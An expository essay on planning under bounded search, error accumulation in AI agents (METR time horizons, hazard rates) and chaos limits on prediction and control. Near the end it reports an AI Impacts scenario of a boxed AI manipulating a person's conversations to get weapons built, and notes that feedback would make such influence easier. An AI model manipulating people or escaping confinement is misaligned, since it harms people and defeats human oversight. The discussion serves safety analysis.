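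Perfect play secures a draw in both games, so neither player can guarantee a gain over a draw. A faster computer can't find a winning strategy because there isn't one. Chess may also be a draw under perfect play. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, and Takizawa thinks solving chess may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines.

A player with a perfect drawing strategy can still win if the opponent makes a mistake, but the strategy may not exploit mistakes well. The checkers proof doesn't always show how to win after a losing move, and Takizawa doesn't promise that his program will exploit a blunder. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player ever, had no proof, yet he lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

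## Planning with limited search and unreliable steps

Tinsley, like every human player, could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play. Planning this way because time or computing power is limited is called bounded search.

A bounded planner usually works in a loop. It looks a few steps ahead, scores the positions it reaches, takes the first step towards the best of them, observes what happens and plans again. A simple chess score counts each side's pieces, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook worth five. The score replaces a search of everything after the last step examined, so any guarantee the planner has covers only the steps up to that point.

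This can produce bad moves even when the program makes no mistake in its search. Suppose a chess program searches six moves ahead and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop on the sixth. If it first gives away a pawn with a threat that the opponent must answer, it won't lose the bishop until the seventh move, which the search doesn't reach. Losing a pawn scores better than losing a bishop, so the program gives away the pawn, and a few moves later it loses the bishop too. Hans Berliner, a chess champion and programmer, called this the horizon effect.

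### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon asked how people choose when they can't work out which option is best. He proposed that they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. He soon named this satisficing.

Suppose a trader is looking for a pitch. Pitches are worth anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and inspecting one costs 0.2. A trader who inspects fifty pitches pays 10, and the best of them is worth about 9.8 on average, for a loss of about 0.2. A trader who takes the first pitch worth at least 8 inspects five on average, at a cost of 1, and gets a pitch worth 9 on average, for a gain of 8. Stopping early gives up about 0.8 in pitch value but saves 9 in inspection costs.

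A standard of 8 happens to be the best choice here, but the trader would need to know how the values are spread to calculate that. Simon thought people usually lack this information, so they lower their standard when good options are hard to find and raise it when they are easy to find. A trader who first hears several bad pitches may therefore settle for a poor one and never learn what the next pitch would have been worth.

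Satisficing suits a planner who wants a guaranteed gain, because the planner can stop at the first plan that beats the baseline in every listed outcome. However, a trader who thought of postcards first would stop there and never consider the café.

### Planning again after every step

In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, the planner works out the best sequence of actions for a fixed number of steps but carries out only the first action. It then observes the result and works out a new sequence that reaches one step further. The main advantage is that the planner has to respond only to the outcome that actually occurs.

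A planner who repeatedly replans over a short horizon can miss actions that pay off beyond it. Suppose a trader can spend 2 on advertising in any month and earn an extra 5 three months later. A trader who plans only two months ahead sees the cost but not the benefit, so doesn't advertise. Even if the trader replans every month, they never advertise, because the payoff is always three months away.

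A longer horizon would solve this but require more computation. Alternatively, the trader could keep the short horizon and value each advertisement at 5 in future sales, but the decision would then be right only if that estimate were accurate.

A short horizon can also be dangerous. A driver in fog who can see 50 metres but needs 80 to stop may find that each next second looks safe and still hit a wall. Driving slowly enough to stop within 50 metres avoids this. More generally, a receding-horizon planner can stay safe by taking only steps that leave it with a fallback it has already checked, as long as the check covered everything that then happens.

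### Monte Carlo tree search

A planner can also look further along some lines than others. Monte Carlo tree search, which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 for programs that play Go, builds a tree of positions by repeating four steps:

1. Follow the tree from the current position, at each point choosing a move that has done well so far or that the program has rarely tried.
2. At the edge of the tree, add a new position.
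3. Estimate the value of that position, for example by playing random moves until the game ends.
4. Add the result to the record of every position along the path.

For the first step, many programs use a rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year. It picks the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where the move has won w of its n trials, N is the total number of trials from that position, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1, one move has won 36 of 60 trials and another has won 5 of 10. The first scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87 and the second 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15. The program tries the second move next because its win rate is less certain after only ten trials.

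Unlike alpha-beta pruning, which skips only lines that can't affect the decision, this method neglects lines that probably don't matter, so it can't prove that a move is sound. If only one of an opponent's 35 replies refutes a move, the move will look excellent until the program has tried that reply often enough. AlphaGo, which used neural networks to decide which moves to examine, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four of their five games in 2016. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had given about a one in ten thousand chance of being played by a human.

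### Planning at several levels of detail

People who plan a trip usually choose a flight before working out how to get to the airport, and they don't plan individual footsteps. This greatly reduces the search. With ten choices at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion possible sequences. If the planner first fixes two milestones, after the fourth and eighth steps, each of the three stretches has 10,000 possible sequences, or 30,000 in all. Even with ten candidates for each milestone, searching every stretch between them separately means checking about 1.2 million sequences.

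Computer scientists use the same idea in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) describes how ready-made sequences of actions, called options, reduce the number of decisions a program has to make.

The planner gives up any route that doesn't pass through the milestones, possibly including the best one. The rough plan may also turn out to be impossible in detail, for instance because no train arrives early enough for the flight. The planner then has to change the milestones, which adds back some of the search they saved.

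### Chains of required steps

Even a good plan can fail when carried out. Suppose a plan has twenty steps that must all work, and each works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole plan works with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. For a 90 percent chance overall, each step would have to work about 99.5 percent of the time.

If each attempt at a step succeeds 90 percent of the time, allowing one independent retry per step raises a 20-step plan's chance of success from about 12 percent to about 82 percent. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 percent of the time, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰. Successful plans need only about two retries on average.

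But a planner can retry only after noticing the failure. If half of the failures go unnoticed until it is too late to retry, each step works 94.5 percent of the time and the plan's chance of success drops to 32 percent. The drop is the same if the planner notices every failure but half of them have a cause that will make the second attempt fail too.

### Several routes to the same goal

Unlike required steps, alternative routes raise a plan's chance of success, because only one has to work. Suppose a trader applies to five lenders, each of which approves 30 percent of such applications. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the trader has about an 83 percent chance of getting a loan.

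But lenders tend to consult the same credit file. Suppose the file may contain an error that makes them all refuse. Each lender's overall approval rate is 30 percent throughout the table, and only how much of the risk they share changes.

| Chance of a fatal error in the file | Each lender's approval rate without the error | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 83% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 72% |
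| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, five lenders are no better than one. In the 50 percent row, even a hundred lenders can't raise the chance above 50 percent. LTCM had a similar problem when its trades in many markets all lost money at once.

Observing the results helps uncover a shared cause. In the 50 percent row, the chance that the file contains an error rises to 86 percent after two refusals. The trader should then check the file before applying to a third lender.

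### The rule of three

Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* contains a popular warning about long chains. In chapter 24, Draco Malfoy remembers his father taking him to a play about two master plotters and then teaching him the Rule of Three: a plot that needs more than three different things to happen will never work in real life. Since only a fool would make a plot as complicated as possible, his father added, the real limit was two.

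The rule is crude arithmetic because it counts events and ignores how likely they are. Three independent events with even chances all happen 12.5 percent of the time, about the same as twenty steps that each work 90 percent of the time. If each of the twenty steps works 99.9 percent of the time, they all work 98 percent of the time, and an ordinary railway journey depends on more than twenty things going right.

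The rule makes more sense for plots against people. Each event in such a plot usually depends on someone else's choice, so it is rarely close to certain. The plotter often can't retry, because a failed attempt may reveal the plot.

### The half-life of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it carry out a task over many steps, so the same arithmetic applies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of how long a task an agent can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task, not how long the agent runs.

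Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, given that it has not failed already. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

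The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The chance of success falls to 50 percent after one half-life, 25 percent after two and 12.5 percent after three. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success. Ord pointed out that a task would behave like this if it consisted of many subtasks and the agent could not recover from failing any one of them.

Under this model, the horizon for any success rate p is the 50 percent horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. The multiplier is 0.322 for 80 percent, about 1/7 for 90 percent, and about 1/70 for 99 percent. An agent that completes half of its five-hour tasks would therefore complete 99 percent of tasks that take about four minutes.

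Ord checked the 80 percent figure against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found a measured ratio of about a quarter, which he considered close enough given the noise. Measurements of later models on METR's original set of tasks are a harder test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5.

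| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction is too high in all four rows, though the results are not independent because the agents attempted the same tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5 it is more than three times too high. A constant hazard would give that model a 94 percent success rate at 27 minutes instead of 80. Some of the gap may be noise. The Decoder reports that the upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. But for a constant hazard to predict the 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes correctly, the model's 50 percent horizon would have to be as short as 84 minutes.

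### Do agents fail less often later in a task?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, when he accepted a new analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The analysis replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull distribution, whose extra parameter, k, lets the hazard change. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

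With k at 0.6, the predicted 80 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, much closer to the measured 27. For GPT-5 it drops from 44 minutes to 21, slightly below the measured 25. Opus 4.5's long 50 percent horizon and mediocre 80 percent horizon had led Ord to expect a k closer to the human one, and he was puzzled that the analysis didn't find that.

The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's own curve, but puts the 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of the length. Nobody knows the true 99 percent horizon, which a planner needs in order to chain twenty tasks together.

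The hazard curve can also fall when no single task gets safer as it goes on. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard in each. Average success is 73 percent for tasks that last half an hour, 59 percent at one hour, 47 percent at two and 38 percent at four. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, 73 percent success at half an hour would mean only 8 percent at four hours. The hazard appears to fall because most of the successes on long tasks come from the group with the ten-hour half-life. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

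In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curves can't settle the question, but that running an agent several times on each task can help. If a task has a constant hazard, succeeding at it twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long with the same hazard. So the curve for two successes at any length should match the curve for one success at double that length. If the hazard falls during a task, the second half of a double-length task is easier than a fresh attempt at the first half, so the matching length is more than double, and if the hazard rises, it is less than double.

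Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the original data, the results for all five leading models pointed against a falling hazard. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the results pointed against a falling hazard for three of the five leading models with enough data, but for none of ten when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with human testers.

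The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent after accounting for the task's difficulty, and that a long task is like a short one that continues. If the second assumption is wrong, the results could mean that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for AI agents, not that agents become less reliable as they work. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths. Until then, if an agent has worked well for an hour, there is little reason to trust its second hour more than its first.

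Repeated runs also show that AI agents' retries are far from independent, unlike those in the chain calculation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves each of the mixed ones half the time, its overall success rate is 50 percent. One retry raises that to 58 percent, whereas an independent retry would raise it to 75 percent, and further retries can't raise it above 67 percent.

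### METR's newest time horizons

In January 2026 METR began using a larger set of tasks to estimate models' time horizons. The change raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 percent, and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, so a large part of any single estimate reflects the choice of tasks.

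By spring, agents were solving too many of the hardest tasks for METR to estimate their time horizons precisely. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

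On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and best read as approximate.

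The update also included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which may explain why coding has improved faster than judgment.

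At these lengths the measure becomes harder to interpret. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it up, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand short tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee notes that a typical one-hour task is almost impossible to divide, and wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down for work that takes several weeks.

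The tasks are also easier than carrying out most plans against an opponent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists the differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, few tasks have tight limits on resources, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake. An agent that can undo its mistakes can try again, which someone plotting against an opponent usually cannot do.

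Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons for everyday work than for METR's tasks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's allowance for unclear instructions and faulty tools. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of four hours. Naam calculates that projections from METR's measurements are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

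Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam says that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, a gap of about three or four times would remain, which messier tasks could explain. Anyone relying on an agent to carry out a plan therefore needs to know its success rate on similar work, timed in the same way.

### Short-sighted first steps

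These measurements don't explain why agents fail on long tasks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that the problem is how agents choose their first steps: a language model reasoning step by step picks whatever looks best now without working out where it leads.

They tested this on questions that require following links through a network of facts. To find the official language of the country where a writer was born, for example, an agent might go from the writer to a town, then to a country, then to a language. Each question came with a part of the network that was certain to contain a route to the answer, and the agent could see every available link. The researchers used the same small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, throughout and compared three ways of choosing a link:

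- Greedy choice takes the link with the best immediate score.
- Beam search keeps several of the best-scoring partial routes, which makes the search wider but uses the same scores.
- Lookahead simulates where each link leads before choosing.

Greedy choice, beam search and lookahead all did worse on questions that needed more steps, but lookahead's performance fell more slowly. Greedy choice and beam search usually went wrong in the first few steps and rarely recovered. The researchers also added traps, links that scored well at first but led away from the answer. Greedy choice and beam search often took these at the first step, and lookahead did so much less often. The three methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all three failed when the agent was forced into a trap. This is good evidence that the first step caused most of the difference between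 the methods.

Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If a score ranks the left door above the right one, one can always construct a world in which the left door leads to nothing and the right door leads to a prize of any size. Beam search has the same weakness, because the right door drops out of the beam if enough worse doors score higher. Looking one step ahead finds the prize if it is one step beyond the door.

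The proof assumes nothing about whether the score reflects the future, so it describes a worst case rather than every model. A good chess score, for example, already contains a lot of information about what is likely to happen later. Any fixed lookahead also fails under the same construction if the prize is one step beyond it, as it was for the trader who planned two months ahead and never advertised.

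Wang and colleagues built their remedy, FLARE, from Monte Carlo tree search and receding-horizon control. FLARE simulates possible futures, uses the results to choose the next action, takes that action and plans again. They report that it improved performance across several benchmarks, and that LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE often beat the much stronger GPT-4o when GPT-4o used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

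Those experiments gave the agents known rules and a reliable way to score what they found. In other settings, an agent's simulations are only as accurate as its model of the world. The finding that agents rarely recover from early errors may also not hold for stronger models, because Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

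### Errors without any choices to make

In Liao's explanation, by contrast, an agent can fail on a long task even if it never has to choose between routes. A language model produces its reasoning one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so small errors can build up.

Liao measures this by the model's decision advantage, which is how much more likely the right conclusion is than the wrong one, given the model's internal state. If each step multiplies the advantage by at most η < 1, the advantage after L steps is at most ρ₀ηᴸ, where ρ₀ is its starting value. For example, if the advantage starts at 0.9, shrinks by 1 percent per step and must stay above 0.1 to be useful, it falls below that level after about 219 steps.

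This has the same exponential shape as Ord's constant hazard, and it doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. But Liao assumes the shrinkage rather than deriving it from how language models work, so the theorem shows what would follow if errors built up this way. Liao reports that performance dropped suddenly in synthetic tasks and text-based games, which fits the theory. Wang and colleagues' result is hard to explain by accumulated noise alone, because changing only the first step removed the difference between methods. Both causes could operate in the same agent.

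Limited search and unreliable steps call for different remedies. Lookahead helps an agent choose a better route, but it doesn't stop errors from building up along the way. Liao proposes dividing the work into short segments and consolidating the results after each one, so that errors don't carry over. For software, the agent can run a set of tests at the end of each segment and repeat the segment if they fail. There is no comparable test for choosing a research direction or judging a philosophical argument, so an agent may carry an error into the next segment undetected.

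## Predicting unstable systems and controlling them

The errors in those chains came from the agent, but some systems magnify small errors however carefully the planner works. A falling pencil speeds up as it tilts, and two weather patterns that start out almost identical can look quite different two weeks later.

Sensitive dependence on initial conditions means that tiny differences in how a system starts grow exponentially. Mathematicians call a system chaotic if it has this property, follows fixed rules and keeps moving within a limited range. A pencil balanced on its tip is unstable but not chaotic, because it soon hits the table and stops.

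### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly a pinball's path becomes unpredictable. He simplifies the game to three disks at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, neighbouring disks are at least L = 5 cm apart, and the ball bounces between them without losing speed.

Imagine two balls heading for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance e apart.

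1. The disk is curved, so the balls hit it at points where the surface faces slightly different ways. The difference in angle is at least e/R.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the balls' new directions differ by twice as much, or at least 2e/R.
3. The balls travel at least L before they reach the next disk, and by then they are at least 2Le/R apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R = 5. Glancing hits multiply it by more, and so would any difference in the balls' starting directions.

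Suppose the starting error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom. After eight bounces the error is 0.04 mm, less than the width of a typical hair. After eleven it is 5 mm, and after twelve it is 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of the next disk may miss it.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a pinball's position and momentum can both be fixed. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the resulting error in position can be as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Even with a starting error that small, a player could predict only about 22 bounces, and in practice heat and imperfect surfaces would cause far larger errors. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces, because the principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely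 than the width of an atom, but this overstates what the principle implies for something as heavy as a pinball.

### What better measurement buys

Let ε be the starting error, δ the largest error the planner can tolerate and g the factor by which errors grow at each step. Predictions remain useful until gᴺε = δ, so the prediction horizon is

N = log(δ/ε) / log g.

For a system that changes continuously, the formula is T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow.

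If each bounce multiplies the error by g = 5, measuring the start five times more precisely lets a player predict one more bounce. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and tolerate an error of 2 cm can predict three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the size of an atom, adds fewer than nine. Search depth grows in the same slow way as computers get faster.

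### How far ahead forecasters can see

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use weather as their main example of chaos. They say that after about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than the historical averages for the place and season. They add that forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially but so has the difficulty of the problem.

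Forecasters can currently predict the weather on a particular day up to about ten days ahead. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used high-resolution models to estimate that reducing today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend this limit by up to five days. They also found evidence of a final limit that would remain even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect data.

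Such a limit can exist because small-scale errors grow faster than large ones. An error in a thundercloud can double within hours, whereas an error in a system of storms takes days to double. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first improvement added five days, the second two and a half, and each later improvement half as much as the one before it, even endless improvements would add only ten days. In pinball, by contrast, each fivefold improvement adds another predictable bounce.

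Machine learning has reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reports that GenCast, a Google DeepMind system that produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the leading conventional system on 97 percent of measures in forecasts of up to 15 days. This result shows that forecasts can improve within the old limit, but not that the limit has moved.

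Vonich and Hakim made a bolder claim in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They adjusted the starting conditions for another DeepMind model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed, and the forecasts then kept some skill for more than 30 days. No forecaster could do this in advance, because the adjustment uses the later weather. The adjustment also partly compensates for GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 percent, with the largest reduction four days into the forecast.

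These models may also be unsuitable for finding the limit of predictability. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Taken at face value, the model's behavior would suggest that the atmosphere is predictable indefinitely. So there is good reason to expect forecasts to improve somewhat, but little evidence that anyone will predict a particular day's weather months ahead.

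### Can a planner calculate its own horizon?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no computer-based agent can calculate, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead to trust its predictions. He combines the standard formula for this horizon with two results from logic: Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine in every case whether another program will ever stop, and Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of reasoning capable of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

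Ganguly reasons that an agent would have to check every future time to find how long its predictions stay accurate, and he compares this to Turing's problem. But in his own formula, errors grow at least at a certain rate, so the predictions must fail by a known time and the agent doesn't need to check later times. In Heninger's pinball, with an atom-sized starting error, the agent needs to check at most eleven bounces, though checking them for every starting position may be laborious.

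A version of the claim might hold for agents that don't know how fast errors grow. Proving it would require a way to turn any program into an environment whose horizon reveals whether the program stops, and Ganguly doesn't give one. The step from Gödel's theorem is also incomplete, because a system that can't prove its own consistency can still prove many other things, and Ganguly doesn't show that it can't prove its predictions are accurate.

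Even if the claim were true, it would matter little to most planners, who don't need the exact maximum and can use a cautious estimate. Weather forecasters make such an estimate by comparing old forecasts with what happened, though this record may mislead if conditions change.

### From unpredictability to a ceiling on skill

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that a superintelligence would fall well short of this. By superintelligence they mean something with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument has five steps:

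1. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially.
2. Some uncertainty always remains. Instruments have finite precision, calculations contain rounding errors, outside forces interfere, and heat and quantum effects add noise.
3. So nobody can reliably predict the details beyond some horizon, however intelligent they are.
4. Planning depends on predicting what one's actions will lead to.
5. So where success depends on a chaotic system, extra intelligence helps less and less, and there is a low ceiling on skill.

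Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could do much better than humans at many tasks. They also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its details are not. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can estimate its takings for the year quite well. Such estimates fail only if the odds themselves change unpredictably, which Heninger and Johnson say can happen in more complicated kinds of chaos.

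The first three steps are sound. The fourth is much weaker, because planning requires some predictions but not necessarily long or detailed ones. Heninger says in his essay on pinball that without predictions "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well", but expert pinball players do perform consistently well.

### How experts play pinball

Critics of the essay replied that predicting a ball is different from playing the game. They also pointed out that Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion about skill if the calculation had given 120 bounces instead of 12, so the calculation can't show where the ceiling on skill is.

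Heninger writes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They stay away from the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. He sees this as support for his argument, since the players have to avoid what they can't predict. But it also shows that an unpredictable region of the board need not limit the score, because a player can repeat a reliable shot for as long as their concentration lasts.

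Catching the ball resets the error. If a player can place the ball to within 0.1 mm and a shot multiplies the error by five, the ball returns with an error of 0.5 mm. The player catches it and starts again from 0.1 mm, so the thousandth shot is no less accurate than the first. Predicting a thousand bounces in advance would require knowing the starting position to about 2,300 more binary digits than the final position.

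Heninger's ceiling still applies to the goal of his simplified game, which is to keep the ball among the three disks for as long as possible. The player can't touch the ball after launching it, so the result depends entirely on the launch. In general, a system's unpredictability limits a planner who has to commit to a fixed plan and can neither intervene nor choose an easier route.

The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos is common and makes planning impossible, humans shouldn't be able to plan either. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos rules out superintelligence. It is less effective against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some skills have low ceilings. It also doesn't settle how much predictable structure humans have yet to use.

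Chaos rules out some plans that people attribute to a superintelligence. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger's essay, describes one. An AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a long chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. If the AI can do nothing after its first remark, this is a fixed plan that has to predict every later link, and chaos would almost certainly spoil it. An AI that could watch what happened and speak again would have a much easier task.

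The same distinction between prediction and control applies to influencing people. AI Impacts argues that where a brain behaves chaotically, even a perfect copy would stop matching it within about a second, which would make people harder to manipulate. But a salesperson can influence a customer without predicting their next thought, by listening to their answers and adjusting. Another AI Impacts page acknowledges that humans might be controllable even if they are not predictable. The salesperson's influence may fade once the customer leaves, because the salesperson can no longer see the customer's reactions or respond to them.

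### Balancing a broom

When you balance a broom upright on your hand, you watch which way it leans and move your hand to correct it, without predicting its path for the next minute. Engineers call this feedback. The controller measures the error, acts to reduce it and measures again. Receding-horizon control is also a form of feedback.

Some unstable systems don't even require observation. If you hold a pendulum upside down and let go, it normally falls. But if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it stays upright and returns there after a small push. This device is called Kapitza's pendulum, after the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza, who explained it in 1951. For a light rod with a weight at the end, the condition is

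a²ω² > 2gl,

where a is how far the pivot moves each way, ω is the angular frequency of the vibration, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the rod's length. For a 20 cm rod and a pivot that moves 1 cm each way, this means about 32 vibrations a second.

The motor in Kapitza's pendulum vibrates in the same way whatever the pendulum does, so it doesn't use feedback, though people sometimes cite it as an example. On average, the shaking pushes the rod towards the vertical more strongly than gravity pulls it away, so small errors stop growing and nobody needs to track them. The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* notes that fast vibration can also hold a double pendulum upright, although a freely swinging double pendulum is a standard example of chaos.

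Sensitive dependence can help a controller, because a small push in the right place has a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used small rocket burns and several flights past the Moon to redirect ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel left, to the comet Giacobini–Zinner, which it reached in 1985. This worked because few things disturb a spacecraft and engineers could calculate what each burn would do. A small push of air can't be used to prevent a hurricane in the same way, because many other things disturb the atmosphere and nobody can calculate what the push would do.

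### How much a controller has to observe

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount of observation needed to control an unstable system by feedback. Take a simple system in which the error x follows

x(t+1) = 5x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u is the controller's correction and w is a new disturbance that stays within fixed limits. This is a linear analogue of the pinball, with the same fivefold growth but with a correction at every step. Suppose the sensor sends R bits per step, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

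At first, x could lie anywhere in a range of width W. With R bits, the controller can identify which of 2ᴿ equal parts of that range contains x. It then makes its correction as if x were at the middle of that part. The remaining uncertainty, W/2ᴿ, grows fivefold before the next observation.

- With two bits there are four parts, so the uncertainty is multiplied by 5/4 at each step and control eventually fails.
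- With three bits there are eight parts, so the uncertainty is multiplied by 5/8 and shrinks until only the effects of new disturbances remain.

Control therefore requires 2ᴿ > 5, or R > log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per step. The rate has to hold only on average, so a sensor that alternates between two and three bits is enough. Two papers from 2004, Nair and Evans's *Stabilizability of Stochastic Linear Systems with Finite Feedback Data Rates* and Tatikonda and Mitter's *Control Under Communication Constraints*, established general versions of the theorem. If errors grow in several independent directions, the rate must exceed the sum of the base-2 logarithms of their growth factors. Two directions that each grow fivefold per step require more than 4.64 bits per step.

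To predict each additional bounce, you need to know the starting state to 2.32 more binary digits, so a long prediction requires an impossibly precise first measurement. A controller needs slightly more than the same number of bits at each step, but it can collect them as it goes, so a cheap sensor can be enough if it keeps working.

The theorem applies while errors are growing. In Kapitza's pendulum, the vibration stops them from growing, so the pendulum needs no observation and doesn't contradict the theorem.

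### When steering fails

To control an unstable system, a controller needs enough information, and needs it in time. If errors grow fivefold at each step, a three-step delay multiplies an error by 5³ = 125, so an error of 0.1 mm grows to 12.5 mm before the controller responds. New disturbances add to this error. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 mm arrives at every step, a controller with a perfect sensor and no delay can keep the error within 0.1 mm. With a three-step delay, the smallest limit it can guarantee is 0.1 × (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) = 15.6 mm.

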